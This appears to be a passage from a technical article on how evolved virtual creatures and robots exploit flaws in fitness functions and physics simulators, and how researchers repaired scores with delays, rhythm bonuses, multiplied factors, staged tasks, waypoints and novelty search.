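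A tall creature could still exploit Sims's measure by pulling up its feet faster than it falls, so that it briefly clears the ground without jumping. Krcah could have scored the rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height, which would not reward pulling up the feet, but then a creature could start in a crouch and score by standing up.

### Errors in the simulated physics

Creatures that fall over exploit a flaw in the score, since a real tower would also move its centre of mass as it fell. Other creatures scored well only because the simulator got the physics wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers in Sims's early experiments that twitched small body parts very quickly and swam at unrealistic speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which calculates each new position and speed from the values at the previous step, as if nothing changed in between.

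The error is easy to calculate for a weight on a spring with no drag. If the weight swings *f* times per second and the program takes steps of length *h*, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²

A weight on a real spring would gain no energy, but in a simulation with steps of a thousandth of a second, one that swings once per second gains about 4% each second, which is easy to miss. One that swings ten times per second has about 51 times its initial energy after one second. A creature that twitches fast enough therefore gains energy from the simulation's error, and selection for speed favours it.

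Sims's published system used a more accurate integration method that estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the time steps. This reduces the false energy that fast movement produces in any body. A penalty on twitching would have worked less well because it would also have lowered the scores of creatures that swam well with quick strokes.

Sims's jumpers exploited a different error, a fault in how the simulation handled collisions. When they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the fault threw them into the air.

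Nick Cheney and colleagues had similar trouble with soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. In one long step, the bottom cells of such a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a large upward force, and the robot vibrated across the floor.

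Cheney's group adjusted the step length calculation to reduce sinking, added damping when a robot touched the ground, and raised the minimum body size. The step length was the source of the error. The size limit mainly kept the search away from bodies where the error was large, but it also excluded any small robot that moved without exploiting the error.

In these cases the creatures did travel within the simulated world, so a better measure of distance would not have helped. In the video game NERO, evolving robots developed a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls players had built as obstacles. After the developers fixed the bug in the game engine that made this possible, the robots walked around the walls.

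### A penalty on moving the head

Designers can also keep the distance score and add terms for the style of movement. *Emergent Morphology*, an early project on animated walkers, rewarded creatures for a high average head height and penalised them for the length of the path the head traced and for hitting the head on the ground. The weight on locomotion was fixed, while the weights on the head terms varied between experiments.

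All the populations got better at moving, but often at the expense of the head. In some, creatures swung it wildly to shift their weight or used it as a foot. *Emergent Morphology* acknowledges that choosing the fitness weights was hard.

An invented example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose fitness is the distance travelled minus *w* times the length of the head's path. A calm walker travels 5 metres, and so does its head. A second creature, which swings its head, travels 8 metres while its head travels 18.

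| Penalty weight *w* | Calm walker | Head swinger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −10 |

The calm walker wins only if the penalty's weight exceeds about 0.23. But the head has to travel with the body, so the penalty also reduces the reward for walking, and at a weight of 1 a perfectly calm walker scores no more than a creature that lies still. The right weight depends on how much distance swinging the head adds, which changes as the bodies evolve. Measuring the head's movement relative to the body would avoid penalising travel, but a designer would still have to choose the weight.

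### What later builders had to change

Sims's system was hard to copy because it needed a powerful computer and an accurate simulator. In 1999 and 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt it on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine, software that computes forces and collisions. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that the fitness function was surprisingly difficult to get right, even when they only wanted creatures to move forwards.

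Taylor and Massey's simplest score was the distance moved by the creature's centre of mass. In water, it favoured creatures that pushed off once and then drifted to a halt. These outscored most of the random creatures in early generations, but many populations then stopped improving, apparently because no easy mutation turned the single push into a repeated stroke. Taylor and Massey also tried giving extra weight to late movement, as Sims had. This helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

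They thought longer trials might have helped in some cases, but would have taken more computing time. In the invented example above, a 20-second trial would put the steady swimmer ahead without any extra weighting, since at 0.3 metres per second it would cover 6 metres against 4.4.

A fitness function that measures movement in separate periods must also specify which directions count. If it counts every direction equally in each period, a creature can change course without losing fitness, as with the rocker. Counting only one direction requires the designer to choose it and gives no credit to a good swimmer that happens to head the other way.

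To save time, Taylor and Massey stopped a trial halfway if the creature had covered less than a fifth of the distance that the worst creature carried over from the previous generation had covered in a full trial. This shortcut may have favoured the single push, because a creature that pushes off at the start passes the test easily, while one that gathers speed slowly may not.

Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey experimented with scoring the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least, so an unfolding creature gained little if one end stayed near the start. Sims's rule for jumpers similarly required a creature to move its whole body to score.

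Taylor and Massey concluded that a fitness function designed carefully enough could presumably exclude all the unwanted behaviours. They were reluctant to rely on one because they wanted to describe a behaviour in general terms and have the computer work out the details. Simple scores sometimes produced good swimmers, including snakes and corkscrews. Taylor and Massey also inspected runs after a few generations and continued only those that looked interesting, so their gallery, like Sims's, does not show a success rate.

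In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon scored creatures on the distance they covered in one fixed direction. Each trial lasted 100 simulated seconds, and measurement began only after the first 12.5, so any distance a creature gained by falling over before then did not count. Of 15 runs, one never produced an effective way of moving, and another started improving so late that its result was still poor at the end.

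The delay is simpler than Sims's settling period, but a creature that balanced for 12.5 seconds and then fell would still get credit for the fall. That credit would be small because the trial is long. A fall that moves the centre of mass 2 metres adds only about 0.02 metres per second when averaged over the remaining 87.5 seconds, a tenth of what it would add in a ten-second trial.

Most of the runs also made little progress at first, because the early creatures turned their joints as far as they would go and stopped. Sims's control networks could include ready-made oscillators, but Miconi and Channon used only standard artificial neurons, so several neurons had to work together to produce a repeated movement. Scores rose quickly once a first oscillation appeared. Taylor and Massey had dealt with this problem by making oscillators more common in their random starting creatures, which makes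 rhythm easier to find without rewarding it in the score. Some designers of two-legged walkers have added such a reward.

Chaumont, Egli and Adami also reproduced many of Sims's walkers in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*. They describe awkward "rolling" and "pushing" gaits that seemed to be temporary, so a crude gait does not always trap the search.

They then evolved catapults, scored by the distance between the thrown block and the centre of gravity of the rest of the body. A creature that never let go would score almost nothing, so they built in a circuit that always released the block eventually. This avoided the bootstrap problem without a bonus for letting go. To save time, they could also end a trial once the block had come to rest, which limited what a creature could gain by dropping the block and walking away from it.

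### Which repairs carried over

The most lasting fixes based the reward on the whole body or on sustained movement. Miconi and Channon kept the practice of ignoring the start of the trial, and 13 of their 15 runs produced effective movement. They also used long trials and a fixed direction, so it is unclear how much each choice contributed. Giving extra weight to late movement was less reliable, as Taylor and Massey found, because it does not create the missing steps between one push and many. A new measurement can fail as badly as the old one if it still depends on a single part of the body, as Krcah's second score did.

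Repairs to a simulator's physics usually can't be reused unchanged in another simulator, though a scoring rule can. Taylor and Massey's engine had its own weakness. When creatures moved too violently, its errors grew until their body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey stopped any trial that produced too many engine warnings and checked for impossible speeds. These checks removed the affected creatures but didn't correct the physics. Chaumont and colleagues avoided some of the instability by allowing each hinge to turn about only one axis, which also ruled out bodies with more flexible joints.

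Whether such a creature is an exploit depends on what the designer wants. The biologist Thomas Ray used the same engine as Taylor and Massey but chose the parents by eye. He deliberately kept some creatures whose parts flew apart, as long as the parts always came back together.

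## Two-legged walkers: when a bonus for rhythm helps

Rewarding rhythm has helped to produce two-legged walkers, although rewarding back-and-forth movement trapped the rocking body. In *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, Reil and Husbands (2002) evolved controllers for a simulated pair of legs joined at the hips, with no torso, feet or ankles. Each hip could swing forwards and sideways, each knee could bend, and each leg ended in a small sphere.

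The controller was a network of ten artificial neurons, all connected to one another. Six of them set target angles for the joints, and spring-like muscles pulled the joints towards those angles. The network received no signals from the body, so it had to generate the walking rhythm by itself, as circuits called central pattern generators do in animals. The search adjusted the strength of each connection and the bias and response speed of each neuron. In each generation, copies of the better half of a population of 50 replaced the worse half, with about one mutation per controller.

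A walker's fitness was its distance from the starting point when the trial ended. A trial lasted up to 50 simulated seconds but ended early if the walker's centre of gravity fell below a fixed height. Measuring from the starting point favoured walking in a straight line, and the height limit prevented crawling or dragging. A walker that fell after five metres still scored five, so the score rewarded partial progress without a separate term for it.

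Reil and Husbands ran this search 100 times, for 120 generations each. Ten runs produced stable walkers, which averaged 20.6 metres in 50 seconds and could apparently walk indefinitely. In the other 90 runs, the best walkers fell over after 7.9 metres on average. The gaits varied widely. Some walkers went backwards or limped, and several kept their knees straight, which gave them longer strides.

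### Legs that moved only while the network settled

Most of the failed controllers had no lasting rhythm. Every neuron starts a trial with zero activity, and the network then settles into a repeating or constant pattern. If the pattern is constant, the target angles stop changing and the legs hold a pose. The body moves only while the network is settling, then topples.

Selection can make this movement longer or better timed, but neither change makes the walker repeat it. The search stalls for the same reason it did with the swimmers that pushed off once and drifted.

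Reil and Husbands added a reward for cyclic activity, and the share of successful runs rose from 10% to 80%. They do not give the reward's formula or weight, or the number of runs behind the 80%, so readers cannot tell how carefully a designer would have to tune the reward.

### Why the computing time did not fall as much

The number of stable walkers per unit of computing time did not rise eightfold. Reil and Husbands explain that the failed trials had taken little computing time, because the program ended a trial as soon as the walker sank too low.

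Suppose a successful run costs *S*, a failed run costs *U*, and a fraction *p* of runs succeed. The average cost of one stable walker is then

cost = S + U × (1 − p)/p

This comes to *S* + 9*U* when 10% of runs succeed and *S* + 0.25*U* when 80% do. In the table, *S* is 1 and *U* takes several invented values.

| Cost of a failed run | Cost per walker at 10% success | Cost per walker at 80% success | Gain |
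|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.13 | 4.9 times |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.03 | 1.9 times |

If failed runs take very little compute, a designer who needs one good walker can skip the bonus and rerun the search. But this depends on a success rate as high as one in ten. If only one run in ten thousand succeeded, failed runs would use most of the compute even if each took a tenth as much, and the bonus would help far more.

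### Why rhythm did not become a trap

The rocking body stalled because extra speed did not raise its score. Reil and Husbands still scored walkers on their distance from the starting point, so a walker that marched on the spot could gain by moving forward.

The effect of the bonus also depends heavily on whether it has a limit. The table compares two bonuses for four invented walkers: a fixed 5 points for any sustained rhythm, and one point for every swing of a leg.

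| Walker | Distance | Swings | Distance only | With fixed bonus | With a point per swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topples while settling | 3 m | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shuffles slowly | 2 m | 50 | 2 | 7 | 52 |
| Marches on the spot | 0 m | 100 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Walks | 20 m | 50 | 20 | 25 | 70 |

Distance alone ranks the toppling walker above the shuffling one, although the shuffler is the better parent. The fixed bonus reverses that order. It gives every rhythmic walker the same 5 points, so they are still ranked by distance among themselves. If each swing earns a point instead, marching on the spot scores higher than walking, and the search favours the rocker again.

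Rhythm was also a good behaviour to reward because every walking gait needs it and small mutations can turn a poor rhythm into a better one. Reil and Husbands cite a student project in which Rendel found that evolution could gradually change the size and period of one joint's cycle without disturbing the others.

### Rhythm rewards in recent robots

In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a small robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*, and used reinforcement learning to train a simulated version. They added a reward for angular velocity to encourage it to roll. When this reward dominated, the robot behaved very like the rocker, rocking in place to maximise its spin. When the reward for heading towards the target dominated, it hopped like a frog.

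No weighting of the rewards produced proper rolling until Sripada and Warrier locked the outer hip joints at 90°, which turned the legs into the spokes of a wheel. The robot could then hardly spin without travelling, so the reward for spin no longer conflicted with the reward for progress.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot*, used a rhythm reward with a built-in limit. A number called the phase records where each leg is in its cycle, as an angle on a circle. The program collects a leg's phases over one gait period and finds the largest gap between them. The leg's coverage is the fraction of the circle outside that gap, so a motionless leg scores 0 and a leg that goes all the way round scores close to 1. The reward is

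coverage reward = average coverage of the four legs + lowest coverage of any leg

If three legs complete the cycle and the fourth stays still, the reward is 0.75 + 0 = 0.75. If all four cover three quarters of the cycle, it is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so the robot gains little by leaving a leg idle. It also gains nothing by cycling faster once it has covered the circle. Separate terms reward travel in the commanded direction. With this combination, the robot learned 22 gaits without recorded movements to copy.

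A rhythm reward usually adds less when other rewards already produce walking. *PGTT* (2025) trained four-legged robots to cross rough ground, with and without a reward for keeping the feet in step with a set rhythm. Removing the reward lowered success on stairs with 7 cm steps from 83.4% to 75.5%, but the robots followed speed commands about as well as before.

### How much of the solution the score contains

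A rhythm bonus builds part of the solution into the fitness function, because the designer already knows that walking is rhythmic. Nelson and colleagues classify fitness functions by how much such knowledge they contain.

| Class | Knowledge of the solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Copy the recorded actions of a human operator |
| Behavioural | High | Turn when the front sensors detect something |
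| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Learn to approach a wall, then a target on that wall |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reach a light, with extra credit for facing it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Same task, with more obstacles as the robots improve |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Catch another robot that is evolving to escape |
| Aggregate | Very low | Count the objects delivered to a nest |

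A behavioural function measures how a robot acts, and an aggregate function measures only what it achieves. A tailored function combines both measures. Reil and Husbands's distance score is close to aggregate because it doesn't specify how the legs should move, and adding their rhythm bonus makes it tailored. Nelson and colleagues found that behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common, and that designers arrived at them by trial and error.

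Building more knowledge into the score does not always improve the result. Nelson and colleagues describe a legged robot that Gomi and Ide evolved in 1998 with a score that multiplied four terms: the number of leg cycles, a measure of balance, and penalties for overloading the motors and for scraping the belly on the floor. The robot developed efficient gaits within 50 generations. But other researchers evolved similar gaits with aggregate scores, so such a detailed score may not have been necessary.

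Nelson and colleagues worry that detailed scores mainly optimise strategies that people have already designed. They suggest starting with a tailored function and switching to an aggregate one, combined with competition, once the robots have some chance of completing the task.

### A formula that blocks three easy behaviours

The best-known behavioural function is for a wheeled robot. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a controller for Khepera, a round robot 55 mm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They ran the whole search on the physical robot, in a narrow looped corridor. The fitness at each step was

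Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here *V* is the average speed of the wheels in either direction, Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three range from 0 to 1. The first factor prevents the robot from standing still, the second from spinning on the spot, and the third from staying close to walls.

Multiplying the factors matters as much as choosing them. The table uses invented readings to compare multiplying the factors with adding them.

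| Behaviour | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spins in the open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pushes against a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Drives carefully | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 2.1 |

Because the factors are multiplied, a robot cannot make up for a complete failure in one by doing well in the others. If they were added, careful driving would score barely higher than doing nothing. The square root increases the penalty for small turns, so a difference in wheel speed of only 0.04 reduces the score by 20%.

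Most robots in the first generations spun in place, and the best ones crept forward at about 2 mm per second. By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smoothly round the corridor without touching the walls. After that they improved only in speed, and never exceeded 48 mm per second, although the motors allowed 80. The controller updated every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot would often have hit a wall before reacting to it.

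None of the three factors measures whether the robot gets anywhere. A robot that drove back and forth along the same straight stretch would keep all three high, much like the rocker, but Floreano and Mondada's robots drove full laps. Khepera has six sensors at one end and only two at the other, and robots that drove with the two-sensor end in front tended to get stuck in corners. This probably lowered the fitness of driving back and forth too, in which case the sensor layout discouraged a behaviour that the formula alone would have rewarded.

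### Removing a factor and adding a battery

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada then removed the middle factor, leaving Φ = V × (1 − i). A robot could now score reasonably well by spinning in the open. But they also added a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and a charging area in one corner, marked by a light. A robot that kept recharging could run for up to 150 steps.

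The program added up the score over the robot's life and divided the total by 150. A robot that spun until its battery ran out could therefore score at most 50/150, or 0.33, while Floreano and Mondada estimated that about 0.7 was achievable. The robot scored nothing while on the charging area, so staying there could not raise its total. After ten days and 240 generations, the best robot roamed the arena and usually returned to the charger with about a tenth of its battery left, although the scoring formula had no term for the charger.

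When Floreano and Mondada put obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robot did not learn to recharge regularly. Adding the obstacles only after the robot could find the charger helped somewhat, but even after almost 1,000 hours the best robots reached the charger from only a few starting positions.

### Changing the score in stages

Staged evolution, also called incremental evolution, first selects for a simple ability and then changes the task or the score. The most thorough example for simulated creatures is Chaumont and Adami's *Evolution of sustained foraging in three-dimensional environments with physics* (2016). They wanted creatures made of jointed blocks to walk to one food item after another, wherever each appeared.

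Their basic score multiplied together a term for every time step:

(1 + d₁) × (1 + d₂) × (1 + d₃) × …

Each *d* is how much closer the creature got to the food in that step. For the same total distance, the product is largest when the steps are equal. Two steps of 1 give 2 × 2 = 4, while a step of 2 followed by a pause gives 3 × 1 = 3. The formula therefore favours a steady gait over a lunge without measuring rhythm.

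It did not work alone, and Chaumont and Adami changed it several times:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The best creatures hardly moved | Multiply the score by the distance between start and finish |
| Creatures became fast but steered badly | Count no more than 1 metre of that distance |
| Approaching distant food could pay better than reaching nearby food | Add a bonus for each item reached |
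| Creatures reached one item and kept going the same way | Halve the reward for approach after each item reached |

The 1-metre limit works like the fixed rhythm bonus in the invented example. It helps creatures that can barely move but gives no advantage to those that have already learned to walk.

Chaumont and Adami also made the task harder in stages. In the first stage, food appeared in four directions, 10 metres away, with random shifts of up to 1 cm. They ran 400 searches of 40 generations, and only 3% produced creatures that took different paths to different food. They inspected the results by eye, chose one founder, and filled the next set of populations with copies of it. They then increased the random shifts to 50 cm, and later to 5 metres.

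Starting with a small shift in the food's position seems to have been essential. 200 runs that started with shifts of 50 cm produced nothing of interest, and nor did 500 runs that started with shifts of 2 metres, even after 100 generations. If the food moves about too much, the early creatures' scores depend on luck, and selection cannot favour those that steer slightly better.

After two transfers, the best creature could reach a first item anywhere around it, but then reached the next only about 28% of the time, so Chaumont and Adami stopped rewarding the first item. Most runs made little difference, and several of the others produced creatures that reached the first item only about 40% of the time but rarely missed a later one. One exception reached the first item about 80% of the time and became the next founder.

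In the last stage, the score was the number of items reached. One of the final creatures reached the first item in 99% of trials and missed about 4% of the later items. In Nelson and colleagues' classification, the search had moved from a tailored score to an aggregate one, as they had recommended, but without direct competition between creatures.

Learning one skill first can also make a later one harder to evolve. In some runs, Chaumont and Adami put food only in front of and behind the creatures, which learned to wiggle forwards and backwards. When these creatures were moved to a task with food on all four sides, they did much worse than creatures that had trained on that task from the start. Most mutations to the wiggle reduced fitness so much that the mutants died out before they could learn to turn. Nelson and colleagues make the related criticism that staged scores require the designer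 to plan the path as well as the goal, and that for a hard task there may be no practical way to find a good path.

### Weights and schedules

Another way to reward intermediate behaviour is to keep every term in the score and adjust the weights. The early animated walkers often moved better at the expense of keeping the head steady, but when the penalty for head movement was too heavy, the whole population stopped moving. A reward for holding the head high produced upright bodies, but they balanced on a thick tail, like a tripod.

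Recent work in reinforcement learning often changes the weights of reward terms during training. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained controllers for many different robot bodies, starting all penalties at zero and raising them steadily to their final values. This made training less sensitive to the exact weights. The same approach would plausibly have helped the animated walkers, because they could have learned to walk before the penalty for moving the head became strong.

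*Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes a training schedule that resembles staged evolution. A humanoid robot first learns to walk slowly, with rewards for rhythm and for lifting its feet. It then learns to stand, and finally to run at up to 4 metres per second. Training all the gaits together had often caused conflicts between their rewards.

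However, a schedule can leave a robot optimised for an intermediate objective. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt or unmonitored changes can cause this and can also encourage loopholes. It recommends keeping the final objective in the reward throughout and testing against the final task at every stage. Chaumont and Adami's creatures may show a mild form of this problem. When the position of the food did not trigger steering, they walked blindly in one direction, possibly because the score rewarded plain movement until the last stage.

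Researchers also use language models to write the reward functions. *R²E* (2026) assigns language models different roles in an evolutionary search over reward functions, moves gradually from broad exploration to refinement, and keeps the best functions found so far. Its rewards outperformed those of earlier methods on 14 simulated walking and handling tasks. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) evolved rewards for robots that move among people, and the robots navigated better than with hand-designed rewards.

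These systems choose terms and weights automatically, but they still need a score to compare reward functions. That score must also take little computation, because judging each candidate requires training a robot with it. Zhao and colleagues test candidates in three stages to save computing time. Early tests can favour rewards that produce quick initial progress, much as Taylor and Massey's halfway test may have favoured swimmers that pushed off once.

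## Mazes where moving closer to the goal leads to a dead end

Rewarding early progress can fail even when the program tests every candidate in full. A robot trying to reach a lamp in a maze may have to start by moving away from it. A score based on closeness is then called deceptive, because it ranks the steps needed to reach the lamp below steps that lead to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart achieves nothing and the way out begins with pushing them together.

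### A small deceptive maze

In this invented maze, the goal is 10 metres due north of the start. Between them is a pocket with walls on its west, north and east sides. The north wall is 8 metres from the start. The side walls are 3 metres to either side and stop just short of the start, so a robot can drive round them. A robot that drives straight north stops at the north wall, 2 metres from the goal. From the start, it can reach the goal by driving 4 metres west, 10 metres north and 4 metres east.

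Fitness is 10 minus the straight-line distance to the goal, in metres, when the trial ends.

| Where the robot stops | Distance to goal | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 m | 0 |
| In the pocket, 4 m north | 6 m | 4 |
| At the north wall of the pocket | 2 m | 8 |
| On the detour, 4 m west | 10.8 m | −0.8 |
| On the detour, 4 m west and 4 m north | 7.2 m | 2.8 |
| On the detour, 4 m west and 10 m north | 4 m | 6 |
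| At the goal | 0 m | 10 |

A robot on the first leg of the detour scores less than one that stays still. It must cover more than 16 of the detour's 18 metres before it outscores a robot at the end of the pocket, so selection removes nearly every robot that starts on the detour, and the search stalls in the pocket.

The program measures the distance correctly, but distance is a poor guide to how far the robot still has to drive. At the start, the robot had 18 metres to go. From the end of the pocket it has 26, because it has to go back 8 metres and then take the whole detour.

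A designer who knows the route can see this on paper. Usually nobody knows the route, so Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, in which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This definition is easier to apply, but only after a search has failed.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for doing something new. It replaces the fitness function with these steps:

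1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour. In a maze, this can simply be the place where the robot stops.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those *k* behaviours.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.

The score is therefore

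novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where each *d* is the distance to one of the nearest behaviours. The program breeds from the highest scorers as usual. It also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored.

Suppose three earlier robots in the invented maze stopped at the end of the pocket, one stopped 4 metres into it, and one never left the start. The table shows three new robots' scores for *k* = 2.

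| Where the new robot stops | Fitness by distance | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the pocket | 8 | 0 |
| 1 m short of the end | 7 | 1 |
| On the detour, 4 m west | −0.8 | 4.8 |

Scoring robots by novelty reverses the ranking. Once several robots have stopped west of the pocket, that area is no longer new, so robots that get further along the detour score highest.

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, so novelty search still optimises a proxy. Its advantage is that the designer does not have to know which intermediate behaviours lead to the goal. The designer must still choose how to describe behaviour, though, and that choice can also be a poor one.

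### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. The search used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

One set of runs scored robots by how close to the goal they finished. A second scored them by novelty, with the stopping place as the behaviour and *k* = 15. A third gave every robot a random score. The runs were otherwise the same, and each could test up to 250,000 robots. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

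| Score | Medium maze, runs solved | Average robots tested | Hard maze, runs solved | Average robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not reported |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 | not reported |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. The two main methods used the same networks and mutations, so the difference in their results must come from the score.

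Lehman and Stanley then changed the description of behaviour in the hard maze. In one test they recorded each robot's position 200 times, which gave a description of 400 numbers. Novelty search did about as well as before. In another test they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated robots that stopped in the same square as identical. The search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded.

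Novelty search did much worse when it compared robots by their distance to the goal, solving the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats robots in different places as the same if they are equally far from the goal. In the invented maze, a robot that has driven 4 metres west and 10 metres north is 4 metres from the goal, and so is a robot 6 metres into the pocket. If the archive already held the second robot, the first would get no credit for finding the detour.

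### Why falling forward can beat the first steps of a walk

The second experiment used a simulated pair of legs much like Reil and Husbands's. The biped's only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. A trial lasted up to 15 simulated seconds and ended early if the biped fell. One set of runs scored bipeds by the square of the distance between the starting and final positions of the centre of mass.

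For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley recorded the horizontal position of the centre of mass once per second, relative to the start. If a biped fell, the program repeated the place where it fell for all the remaining readings. The record therefore showed how the biped had moved over time as well as where it finished. Two invented bipeds show why this matters:

| Biped | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s |
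|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges forward and falls | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Takes small steps, then falls | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |

As with Sims's falling towers, a biped can move its centre of mass just by toppling. Its first unsteady steps may cover less ground than a forward fall, especially if it then falls sideways or backwards. Selection for distance therefore favours the lunge and removes the biped that had begun to step. With selection for novelty, another lunge scores almost nothing if the archive already holds many, while the small steps score higher because they are new. Once the search has found a few ways to fall, a biped has to stay upright for longer to do anything different.

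In 50 runs of each method, the best biped from each run travelled 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres with the distance score. The longest distance in any run was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance score. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs ended with bipeds that took fewer than four steps.

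Reil and Husbands had dealt with the same difficulty by rewarding cyclic activity. Lehman and Stanley left out such a reward to keep the problem hard. They report no biped runs with random scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from seeking novelty and how much from no longer favouring the longest fall.

### A better objective also solves the maze

Lehman and Stanley suggest that "some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective". They caution against concluding that novelty search is better in general. Even so, their maze results may show only that straight-line distance is a bad score for a maze.

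Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, tested a better score in the same two mazes. They placed invisible waypoints along the correct route and scored each robot by

fitness = n + (1 − d)

Here *n* is the number of waypoints reached, counting the goal as the last, and *d* is the remaining distance to the next waypoint, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of its distance from the previous waypoint. Placing waypoints at the two corners of the detour in the invented maze removes the deception. A robot at the end of the pocket scores 0, one at the first corner scores 1, and one 4 metres further north scores 1.4.

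| Method | Medium maze, average robots tested | Hard maze, average robots tested |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 55,066 | solved in 4 of 30 runs |
| Novelty | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Guided by a person | 6,729 | 7,481 |

Rewarding waypoints worked about as well as novelty search, so the hard maze was not so difficult merely because the search pursued an objective. But someone has to know the route to set the waypoints, and novelty search succeeded without that knowledge, which is arguably the strongest result in its favour.

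The last row comes from six volunteers with experience of evolutionary algorithms. They picked promising robots from a screen and could then ask for direct offspring, a short novelty search or a search for robots closer to the goal. On average, they needed 32 choices and less than seven minutes to solve the hard maze. Being able to see the whole maze does not fully explain their advantage, because the waypoints also contained the route. Woolley and Stanley think people also noticed subtler warning signs, such as a robot that looped back on itself before returning to the right path.

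Woolley and Stanley also recall an earlier experiment with Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. Visitors had evolved a recognisable skull in 74 generations. When Woolley and Stanley made the skull the target of an automated search, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it. Resemblance to a finished picture can therefore be a bad guide to the steps that produced it. But the comparison favours the visitors, because they could end up anywhere and the skull became a target only after they had found it.

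### Results against novelty search

In a student project, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, Riley (2015) tried to repeat the biped result in a much simpler simulation and got the opposite outcome. The biped was a flat figure, 200 pixels tall, with legs that opened and closed like scissors, and it fell if it opened them too far. Fitness was the horizontal distance travelled by one point on the body, as a fraction of the 700 pixels to the edge of the world. A fall swung this point forward, so measuring a higher point gave more credit for falling.

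Riley tried seven heights, with ten runs each. When selection used distance, the average best score was between 0.56 and 0.73. With novelty search, it was 0.19 for a point halfway up the body. A fall alone moves that point about 100 pixels and scores 0.14, so the bipeds from novelty search did little more than take a step or two and fall over.

However, the comparison heavily favoured distance. Riley's appendix lists a population of 100 for the distance runs and only 10 for novelty search, all for 15 generations. Novelty search therefore tested about 150 bipeds per run, whereas Lehman and Stanley's runs had tested hundreds of thousands. The task may not have been very deceptive either, since a biped could steadily increase its distance by shuffling. The result is weak evidence against novelty search on hard problems, but it fits the reasonable expectation that seeking novelty wastes effort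 when the ordinary score already leads towards the goal.

Results on soft robots are mixed. *Improving Evolvability of Morphologies and Controllers of Developmental Soft-Bodied Robots* (2015) evolved robot bodies that grew from a single cell, along with the control of their movements, and found that novelty search produced significantly better robots than selection for performance. William La Cava and Jason Moore found that random search with elitism was also competitive on soft robots. Elitism copies the best candidates unchanged into the next generation, so even a search with no other guidance keeps its best robot. If random search with elitism can compete, an advantage over a distance score does not by itself show that novelty is a useful guide.

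Novelty search has more trouble when there are too many easy ways to behave differently. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive off into empty space and earn novelty by stopping somewhere slightly different, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and search using the distance score solved it in 2 of 100.

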